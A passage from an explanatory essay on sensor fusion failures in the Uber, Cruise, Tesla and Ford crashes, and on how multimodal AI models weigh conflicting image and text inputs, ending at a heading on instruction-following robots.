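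The wrong class may have done harm even without the resets. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, whenever the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to use some of her history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The longest such stretch, when it classified her as a bicycle, lasted only about a second. Several seconds of steady sideways movement would have been harder to reconcile with that prediction. But the NTSB doesn't describe how the software weighted an object's history against the typical goal of its class, so it is unclear whether a longer history would have changed the prediction. Tempe was a fusion failure, but keeping the history might therefore not have prevented the crash unless the software also handled classes differently.

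The NTSB put more emphasis on the operator, naming her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. According to her phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

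That conclusion is compatible with a fusion failure. The operator's job was to catch the software's errors. Her inattention explains why nobody caught this one, but not why the software predicted that a walking woman would stand still.

### Cruise's timeline in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against her signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

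Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with a filing to California's utilities regulator, but blacked out much of the sensor and tracking detail. The safety researcher Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines scattered through the published material. He recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

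| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| About −2 | The Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
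| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The Cruise car had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds before its tracking became intermittent. The published pages don't explain why, but the usual way of matching detections to tracks suggests a possible reason. The system had estimated her speed at 2.6 mph, and the Nissan then carried her at close to 20 mph. A tracker that assumed constant velocity could have misplaced her by almost a metre after a tenth of a second and by about 4 metres after half a second. Its gate might then have rejected the new detections as too far from her predicted position.

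It is uncertain whether better tracking would have prevented the first impact. Exponent calculated that to avoid the pedestrian completely, the Cruise car had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman correctly concludes that physics did not rule out stopping in time, but the software would have had no time to detect her in the lane and respond.

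The Cruise car had a better chance to react earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the car's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its planning software did not consider one. The car also kept going at about the same speed in the second after the Nissan hit her. Koopman argues that a person hit in the next lane should count as a sign of danger, because nobody can predict where that person will end up. On this account, the main failure before the first impact was in prediction.

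Better tracking might still have triggered braking sooner. The car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her. Exponent didn't calculate how much braking sooner would have helped, and the published version of its report doesn't show which sensors still had a clear view of her. A fusion failure before the first impact is possible but unproven.

### A front impact recorded as a side impact

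The evidence is much stronger for what happened afterwards. The car began braking because its software had detected "occupied space" ahead, meaning that something was blocking the road. Detecting occupied space is a useful backup because it lets a car brake for an obstacle that the software can't classify or reliably track.

After the impact, a separate part of the software, the collision detection system, used the object track from just before the impact to work out which side of the car had hit something. By then the lidar sensors could barely detect the woman, who was lying close to the front of the car with only one raised leg in view, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side collision.

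The software had therefore produced two conflicting positions for one person. A quarter of a second before the impact, it braked for something in front of the car, and it then attributed the impact to something at the side. It is unclear from the public version whether the collision detection system had access to the information about occupied space. Either the system had this information and gave it too little weight, or Cruise's design had kept relevant evidence from it.

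The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a front collision of this kind, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane to reach a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Because it had misclassified the front collision as a side collision, it moved off about 0.05 seconds after stopping and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

While the Cruise car was moving, a wide-angle camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. According to Exponent's analysis in the Cruise filing, the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's movement, and this resistance activated traction control 3.8 seconds after the impact. The left rear wheel then rotated at a different rate from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that made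 it stop.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, explained that a diagnostic attributed that difference to a failed wheel speed sensor. The Autopian quotes the passage in *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024). The sensor's reading was correct, as the wheel was on the woman's leg. By luck, the software responded to the supposed fault by stopping the car, which ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that the car took another three seconds to come to rest.

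The Autopian argues that the car lacked object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Software can get a similar effect by coasting a lost track, which means continuing to estimate the object's position for a few seconds after the sensors lose it. Here, such a track would have put a recently struck pedestrian somewhere within a few metres of the car, which is too imprecise for steering around someone but is a good reason not to drive off.

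The dragging is a clear fusion failure on the three-question test. Before the car moved off, the software had detected an obstacle ahead, and the side camera showed the woman's legs. The software nevertheless relied on a track that put her in the wrong place. A correct position would have led to an emergency stop. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driverless systems, also states that the company's updated collision software would have kept the car stationary, but it doesn't describe what the update changed.

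Exponent pointed to the inaccurate track as a cause of the dragging and ruled out the intermittent classification. Cruise's collision software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian, so it responded the same way to "unknown object" and "pedestrian." It could therefore tolerate changes of class, which Uber's system in Tempe could not, but it still failed when it lost the pedestrian's position.

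### Other explanations for the dragging

Cruise's early public account focused on the Nissan's driver. The woman would not have been in the Cruise car's path if the Nissan hadn't hit her, and Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the Nissan played no part in the Cruise car moving off again. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman objects that blaming the other driver, even when the blame is deserved, doesn't help engineers find out what to fix in the automated car.

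The blocked lidar view is a better explanation, and it accounts for much of the bad track. It made fusion harder, but the car had other evidence. The side camera still showed the woman's legs, and the software had already registered an obstacle in front of the car. If every sensor had lost sight of her, the dragging might have come from a shared blind spot.

A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to pull over. But the map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, and the software determined that the car had to keep going. Cruise calls this a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Even so, with a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite recording a side collision. A bike lane with flexible posts ran along the car's right side, which was some evidence that the map was wrong. It is unclear from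 the published analysis whether the software checked the map against the road.

The remaining explanation is the rule for what the car does after a collision. Cruise's software treated the collision as one that might have involved a vulnerable person, but still allowed the car to move because the impact was on its side. Koopman considers this poor safety practice and recommends waiting for a remote operator, even if the car briefly blocks traffic. In this crash, remote staff connected to the car within about 5 seconds. One reported seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. A rule that made the car wait could have prevented the dragging, although it would not have corrected the software's error about where she was.

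Cruise estimated in its recall report that this defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. If the defect had been present throughout, the chance of at least one such collision would have been about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. The crash fits the higher rate better, though one crash can't establish the true rate. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and the cars stayed on the road.

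## When radar and cameras disagree

The Uber and Cruise cars lost track of where a pedestrian was. Ordinary cars with automatic braking have a simpler problem. When the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software must immediately decide whether to brake.

Engineers often use a fixed rule to decide in advance which input to trust when two disagree. Modality dominance occurs when the rule lets one input determine the output even though another is more reliable in that case. For example, one of Ford's cruise control systems gets speed limits from a map and from a camera that reads roadside signs. When the two differ, it uses the camera's reading, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). That makes sense at roadworks, where the map may be out of date. But if the camera reads a sign meant for an exit ramp,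 the same rule overrides the map's correct limit.

Requiring sensors to agree still lets one of them decide the outcome. If radar and camera must both report an obstacle before the car brakes, a sensor that reports nothing always prevents braking, however poor its view. If one report is enough, the decision goes to whichever sensor reports an obstacle.

### Both sensors or either one

Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both report a hazard, it misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of hazards and brakes unnecessarily in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of safe cases. If it brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses only 0.01% of hazards but brakes unnecessarily in 1.99% of safe cases.

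| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms in safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Both must report a hazard | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Either report is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |

Because hazards are rare, accepting either report causes far more errors than requiring both. If one in 10,000 of the situations the software judges is a real hazard, then in a million situations a car that requires both reports misses about two of the 100 hazards and brakes unnecessarily about 100 times. A car that accepts either report misses almost none, but it brakes unnecessarily nearly 20,000 times.

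Braking when either sensor detects a hazard, rather than only when both do, lowers the miss rate by 1.98 percentage points and raises the false alarm rate by the same amount. Since there are 9,999 safe cases for each hazard, the change is worthwhile only if a missed hazard does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a false alarm. A fatal crash could easily be that much worse than a brief slowdown. But in a driver assistance system, the driver is supposed to catch many of the misses, and sudden braking on a motorway can itself cause a crash. Drivers may also switch off a system that keeps braking unnecessarily. All this pushes designers towards requiring both sensors to agree.

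A car can reasonably require less evidence to sound a collision warning than to brake automatically, because an unnecessary chime does less harm than unnecessary emergency braking. In the Ford cars that the NTSB examined, radar alone can trigger a collision warning for a moving object, but automatic emergency braking needs the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, from radar and camera combined.

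These figures depend on the two sensors' errors being independent. A shared cause of error, such as a vehicle that blocks both sensors' view, would make the "both" and "either" rules perform more alike.

### A crossing truck in Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was holding the car at 74 mph. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died.

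Tesla's automatic braking required radar and camera to agree, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The NTSB describes a narrower requirement, that both sensors detect any object the camera couldn't classify as a vehicle. Neither requirement establishes that one sensor detected the truck and the other blocked the response.

The NTSB found no record that the Tesla's system had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Tesla supplied data on 53 variables, but the images that investigators recovered from the camera came from an earlier, unrelated event. A sensor may have picked up something that the car didn't record, but nobody can tell from the surviving data.

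Both sensors may also have missed the truck because of how they were designed. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so it didn't recognize the side of a trailer as a target. Tesla's supplier had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The car might therefore not have braked even if detection by either sensor had been enough to trigger the brakes.

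This limit was common at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers, and none said that the automatic braking in its cars up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic. In track tests, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. NHTSA found no defect. The Williston crash shows a design limit, but there is no proof that the sensors disagreed.

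Fear of false alarms contributed to that limit. NHTSA notes that carmakers designed their object classification to avoid unnecessary braking. It also quotes an earlier research project that had judged braking for crossing traffic impractical in the near term, partly for the same reason. The trade-off therefore affected what the sensors were designed to detect, before the question of combining them arose. Drivers had to watch for crossing traffic themselves, and NHTSA estimates that the Tesla driver could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. In 2019, another Tesla hit a crossing truck at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB.

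### Stopped vehicles at high speed

Radar has difficulty identifying a stopped vehicle straight ahead. To a car travelling at 72 mph, stopped cars, road signs and bridges ahead all approach at 72 mph, while a moving car stands out because its relative speed is different. Koopman told Carrier Management (2019) that the radars typically used for automatic braking can't distinguish well between a sign and a stopped vehicle. A car that braked for everything its radar detected would brake constantly, so designers rely on the camera to confirm that the object is a vehicle.

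That confirmation can come late if another vehicle blocks the view and then changes lanes, which engineers call a cut-out. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, and the Tesla sped up and hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph several seconds later. Nobody was injured. The Tesla warned its driver 0.49 seconds before impact, less than 7 metres from the truck, but never braked automatically.

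A warning without braking could mean that radar detected the truck and the camera didn't confirm it, or that both sensors detected it too late. According to Carrier Management, the NTSB found that the radar and camera system didn't detect the truck in time to brake, but that finding doesn't establish that the sensors disagreed. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the design of Tesla's automation and partly to the driver's inattention.

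Ford went further than requiring radar and cameras to agree. BlueCruise, its hands-free driver assistance system, uses adaptive cruise control to slow the car for traffic ahead, but Ford programmed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed. The threshold is 65 mph according to the NTSB and 62 mph according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the cruise control can still respond to a car it has tracked slowing to a stop.

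Ford's reason was that the sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target at long range, and braking suddenly for a sign or an overpass could endanger the traffic behind. Higher speeds make this problem worse because the car has to decide whether to brake from farther away, where the sensors are much less reliable. A car slowing at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph, but about 173 metres from 72 mph.

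Above the threshold, the cruise control doesn't respond even when radar and camera agree. This is more like a fixed rule to discard one kind of evidence, so it isn't modality dominance. Automatic emergency braking still works at those speeds in principle, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current radar-camera systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. The owner's manual doesn't mention the cruise control threshold.

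### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es with hands-free BlueCruise engaged. On 24 February, one hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a lit motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. The impact pushed the Elantra into a stopped Toyota Prius, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither Ford braked, and both were travelling too fast for the cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle.

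In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the sensor detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but that the system never requested it. It is unknown whether radar, the camera or neither detected the Honda. Like the Williston crash, this one shows a design limit but not a proven conflict between the sensors.

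The Philadelphia car recorded more.

| Seconds before impact | Output of the combined radar and camera system |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, about 5 metres to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Stationary vehicle, still with confidence 0; the system requests a collision warning |

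The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones, and the stationary vehicle was the Elantra. Because the camera system had reported no threat, the NTSB considers it most likely that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from radar, and that radar alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

This is the closest any of these crashes comes to a documented disagreement between radar and camera. The disagreement is still an inference, and it came too late to matter much. If the car had braked at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) from that moment, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 62 mph.

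The more consequential error came earlier, when the forward camera's software reported no threat despite the Elantra being visible. An image the camera saved one second before impact shows the car about 30 metres away, clearly enough for investigators to make it out at only 120 by 160 pixels. Full braking from that point could have reduced the impact speed to about 45 mph. The detection failure occurred within a single sensor's pipeline, so a different rule for combining radar and camera data could have corrected it only if radar had detected the Elantra by then.

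The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. In San Antonio, the NTSB also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

Near misses suggest that the problem extends beyond these two crashes. NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, involving both BlueCruise cars and other Fords with similar systems. The reports without a crash showed a trend of complaints that the cruise control hadn't responded to stopped or slow vehicles. Drivers often said that they had to brake hard or that the car's emergency braking prevented a crash. But these reports don't show how often the speed threshold was responsible, because the sensors may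 have missed some of the vehicles.

### Braking for an empty road

Tesla owners have complained about the opposite error. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly while cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature was on. Complaints typically described a car losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many described sunny roads with shadows across them. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates.

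At least some of the complaints were about actual false alarms. In a 2024 letter to Tesla (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*), NHTSA asked for details of 148 clips already judged to show false-positive slowdowns. But the letter doesn't give the number of clips reviewed, so a rate can't be calculated.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives several reasons:

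- It identified no collisions.
- The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't come to a complete stop, and drivers typically overrode the slowdown with the accelerator.
- Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the problem.
- Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

The agency concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

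The low hazard partly reflects how drivers behaved. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds ends up about 7 metres closer to the car behind if that driver doesn't react. That is harmless at a normal following distance but dangerous if the car behind is tailgating. Thousands of incidents without an identified collision suggest that a brief false alarm usually does little harm, which weakens the case for accepting almost any drawback to avoid one. The argument applies less to emergency braking, which slows the car more sharply and which NHTSA's closing report treats as a separate system.

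These incidents also bear on whether cars need radar. In mid-2021, Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with that change. A camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but a shadow produces no radar echo, so requiring the two sensors to agree could have prevented some of these slowdowns. But NHTSA doesn't say that removing radar caused them. Complaints also rose after news coverage, a recall and the opening of the investigation, which makes it hard to tell how much the cars' behaviour had changed.

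### Tesla's case against radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the change by arguing that conflicting sensors create ambiguity. If radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose which to use. On this view, cameras give a much more detailed picture, so a company should work on improving them instead of on resolving conflicts with a less precise sensor.

The arithmetic gives this argument some support. With the error rates used earlier, an alarm from one sensor multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.99/0.01 = 99, and the absence of an alarm from the other divides them by 99. The two reports cancel out, so the chance of a hazard is still the original one in 10,000.

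If radar is worse than the camera at telling stopped cars from bridges, an alarm from radar alone is even weaker evidence of a stopped car. Always trusting the camera in such cases would make the radar's alarms useless, but trusting the radar would make the car brake for bridges. Ford's speed threshold reflects this difficulty. Ford kept both sensors but didn't trust them enough to let cruise control respond to stationary vehicles at high speed.

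### The case for several kinds of sensor

The two reports cancel only because the example gives both sensors the same error rates in all conditions. Suppose that on an unlit road the camera misses 30% of stopped vehicles, while its false alarm rate and the radar's error rates stay at 1%. A missing camera alarm is then much weaker evidence that the road is clear. If radar alone reports an obstacle, the chance of a real hazard is about one in 330, roughly 30 times higher than before. That could justify a warning or a gradual reduction in speed, though perhaps not emergency braking. A car with only cameras would get no alarm and would continue at the same speed.

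In principle, an extra sensor can't make the best available decision worse, because software that combines its inputs correctly can ignore a sensor when it is unreliable. Tesla's argument must therefore depend on the claim that real software often can't determine when each sensor is reliable. That is plausible, given how crude the rules in these cars have been. But it is also a reason to write better rules, such as ones that take darkness and distance into account.

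Radar's direct measurements of distance and speed are useful even when the sensors agree. Removing radar doesn't remove ambiguity, because a camera-only car still has to distinguish a shadow from an obstacle, with no radar echo to check against. Poor visibility is another concern, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened a deeper investigation into how Teslas handle it.

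Tesla is right that disagreements between radar and cameras are hard to resolve, but the published evidence doesn't show that removing radar is the best response, or that it made Teslas less safe.

### What evidence could decide it

A useful test would compare how many hazards each design misses at the same rate of false alarms. Either number alone is easy to improve by making the system more or less sensitive. Reports of unexpected braking in Teslas without radar fell sharply after the 2022 updates. The software may have become better at recognizing shadows, or it may have needed more evidence before braking and missed more real obstacles. NHTSA's closing report contains no figures on missed hazards that would show which happened.

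The most direct test would be to record drives in cars that carry both sensors, then run two versions of the software on the same recordings, one using only cameras and the other using cameras and radar. Developers would tune each version as well as they could. If Tesla is right, adding radar should reduce misses little or not at all at a fixed false alarm rate, whereas its critics would expect a clear reduction, especially at night and at long range.

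With separate recordings for each version, such a test would need about 4,700 hazards per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. If one situation in 10,000 contains a hazard, that means recording about 47 million situations per version. Using the same recordings for both versions would reduce the number, but probably only large fleets could supply enough. Independent researchers would also need access to the recordings, since a company could favour its own design by tuning the other one badly.

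Tesla's switch allows a cheaper but weaker test. Investigators could compare how often otherwise similar cars with and without radar hit stopped vehicles per mile of assisted driving. They would have to separate the effect of radar from that of software changes made at the same time, and they would need mileage data that NHTSA's crash reports don't include.

Track tests will soon provide some evidence too. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB says this covers the circumstances of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. If camera-only cars pass as reliably as cars with radar, one of the main arguments for keeping radar will be weaker. But a car that brakes too readily can also do well on a test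 with a real obstacle, so the comparison would need to include false alarms in ordinary traffic.

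## When images, text and other inputs disagree in AI models

Engineers at Ford and Tesla chose how their cars combine radar and camera data, so anyone with the code can look up which input takes priority. In a multimodal model, training determines how much weight each input gets, and even the developer has to run tests to find out. The results can be misleading, since an answer that matches a caption and not the photo above it may only show that the caption was better evidence.

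A justified preference for one input over another changes with the quality of the inputs. For example, a model might follow the text when the photo is blurred and the photo when the text is garbled. A fixed preference stays the same regardless of input quality, and an arbitrary preference changes with something irrelevant, such as which input comes first. Fixed and arbitrary preferences both lead to modality dominance, because sooner or later the less reliable input determines the answer.

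### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

Researchers can tell these preferences apart by damaging one input at a time. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) collected 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. In their example, the passage describes a grey sky and the photo shows a blue one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages with random ones, then measured the preferences of four small open models.

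Blur moved the models towards the text, and random words moved them towards the image, so their preferences weren't fixed. To find out what else affected the choice, the researchers fitted a formula:

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀.

Here, s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's, so positive values favour the text. e_T and e_V measure how far the text and the image each move the log-odds on their own, and π₀ is the model's bias before it receives either input. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much each input counts when both are present. If the model is calibrated and the two inputs are independent evidence, both weights are 1.

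Suppose the text contributes 3, the image contributes −2, and the model has no prior preference. With a weight of 0.8 on text and 1 on images, s = 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance that the model chooses the text's answer. The model favors the text even though it underweights it, because the text is stronger evidence. If blur weakens the image's contribution to −0.5, the chance rises to 87%.

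The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences when tested on combinations of blur and noise that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. A rule that always follows the more confident input explained only 45% to 61%, which suggests that the models blend their inputs. Setting both weights to 1 also gave worse predictions, so the models have some bias. But Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" described in earlier research mostly reflects stronger evidence in the text.

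*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's bias towards image or text by finding its "balance point", where it is equally likely to follow either input. Alibaba's Qwen models often followed the image even when they were more certain about the text. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text.

A model's preference for one input can also shift in the right direction but not far enough. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave six models an image and a sentence that indicated slightly different positions for a marker. It compared each model's weights with the ideal ones, calculated from the model's errors with each input alone, much as an engineer would weigh a radar against a camera. All six models gave the image more weight when its ideal weight was higher. But their average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 (practically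 ignoring it) to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

### Why training favours one input

*What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) describes the problem in much smaller networks, trained to recognize 400 human actions in video clips. A network given only the video frames was right 72.6% of the time. Adding the soundtrack reduced this to 71.4%, and also adding a record of motion between frames reduced it to 70.0%.

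The larger network's lower accuracy is surprising because it could have matched the smaller one by ignoring the sound. The researchers found that the network overfits, or starts memorizing its training examples, sooner with some inputs than with others, so no single training schedule suits them all. When they weighted each input's training signal separately, accuracy rose to 75.8%, which showed that the sound was useful.

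Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that for a simplified kind of data, inputs compete during joint training and the network learns to use only some of them. A small example shows how one input can crowd out another. Suppose an image network and a text network each produce a score, and the model adds the scores to get the probability p of the correct answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)),

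where a is the image score and b is the text score. With the usual training loss, the signal that improves each network is proportional to 1 − p. At the start both scores are 0, so p is 0.5 and the signal is 0.5. If the image network learns faster and soon reaches a score of 3, p rises to 0.95 and the signal falls to 0.05 for both networks. The text network now learns at a tenth of the original rate, although it has learned nothing yet. Only examples that the image network gets wrong still produce a strong signal, and the training data may contain few of them.

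Unlike these networks, today's multimodal models usually start as language models that have already learned from a huge amount of text, and developers then train them to use images. The earlier training on text might explain why some models rely more on text than on images. But the proof doesn't cover such models, and many of them rely more on images.

### Mismatched images and captions

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked the models either what was in the image or what the caption said. Each question was about only one of the two inputs, so it had only one right answer.

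Four models with about seven billion parameters each were tested on five sets of images. Nearly all did worse when given both an image and a caption than when given only the relevant input, and most wrong answers came from the other input. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had much more trouble reporting the caption than the image. The results for Qwen2.5-VL depended on the image set. On one set of ordinary photos, it was right about the image 91.7% of the time and about the caption 86.0% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, it was right about the caption 98.3% of the time but about the image only 34.5%.

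The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect a justified preference for captions. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and captions usually describe their images correctly, so a caption is reasonable evidence about a picture that is hard to make out. The same reasoning doesn't justify misreporting the caption, because the caption is legible and the photo isn't evidence of the caption's wording.

The models still had the information. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these classifiers could recover both the image's label and the caption's. By the last layers, they could also detect almost perfectly whether the two matched. This resembles the Uber crash, where the evidence was available inside the system but didn't determine its actions.

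The researchers also looked for attention heads that influence whether the model relies on the image or the caption. A head is one of the sets of attention weights that a layer applies in parallel. They found "router heads", which favour whichever input the question is about, and "promotion heads", which always favour the image or always favour the caption. Multiplying the output of one router head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 44.5%. Doing the same to a promotion head that favours the image raised that accuracy to 47.5%, but reduced accuracy on the captions of the ordinary photos from 86.0% to 55.0%.

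Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, also found a small set of heads that affect the choice, and used them to steer models towards either input without retraining. This gives developers some control over which input a model follows, but someone still has to know which one it should follow.

### The same passage as text and as a picture

Photos and captions contain different kinds of information, so it is hard to say how much weight each deserves. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting written passages either as ordinary text or as a picture of the text. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not their successors.

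In the first test, the passage contradicted something the model consistently believed. Many of the models accepted the passage slightly more often when it was shown as a picture than as text. The difference was large for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted pictures 2.5 times as often as text on one of the two datasets.

The second test gave each model two passages, one as text and one as a picture, that contradicted both the model's belief and each other. The researchers swapped which passage was the picture and averaged the results, so the content couldn't explain a preference for one format. The table shows how often five of the models followed the picture, as a percentage of the cases in which they consistently followed either passage, calculated from the published scores.

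| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 87% | 67% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% | 26% | 61% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 2% | 3% | 11% | 12% |

LLaVA has a nearly fixed preference for text, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preference depends on the order of the passages, at least on ConflictQA, where reversing the order turned a strong preference for text into a strong preference for images. Reversing the order changed the preferred format for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Most of these models switched to whichever passage came last. An apparent preference for text or images may therefore often be a preference for the most recent input.

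The difference between the datasets is also large. NQ-Swap changes only the answer in a passage, while ConflictQA uses completely different passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that format matters more when the two sources have less in common, though they didn't test this separately.

None of the fixes they tried made the models reliably even-handed:

- **Prompting:** Asking the model to consider both sources helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B but made GPT-5.4 less balanced. With the picture first, GPT-5.4's share for the picture rose from 51% to 86%.
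- **Fine-tuning on conflicting examples:** Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share fell from 87% to 76% with the picture last, but stayed at 16% with the picture first.
- **Training on pairs of better and worse answers:** The share barely changed with the picture last and fell from 16% to 6% with the picture first.
- **Adjusting internal activations:** Strong adjustments pushed the model towards text in both orders, which made one imbalance smaller and the other larger.

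Fine-tuning worked best because it didn't make either imbalance worse. The researchers also split images for Qwen2.5-VL into small square views, as LLaVA does. Before this change, Qwen accepted pictures of passages about 1.2 times as often as text. Afterward, it accepted them less than half as often as text. The small views may have made the words harder to read, in which case the new preference for text is partly justified.

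### Robots that ignore their instructions

Normally, a robot's instruction defines its task, and its camera image shows where things are. If the image also determines the task, the person giving instructions has lost control of the robot.

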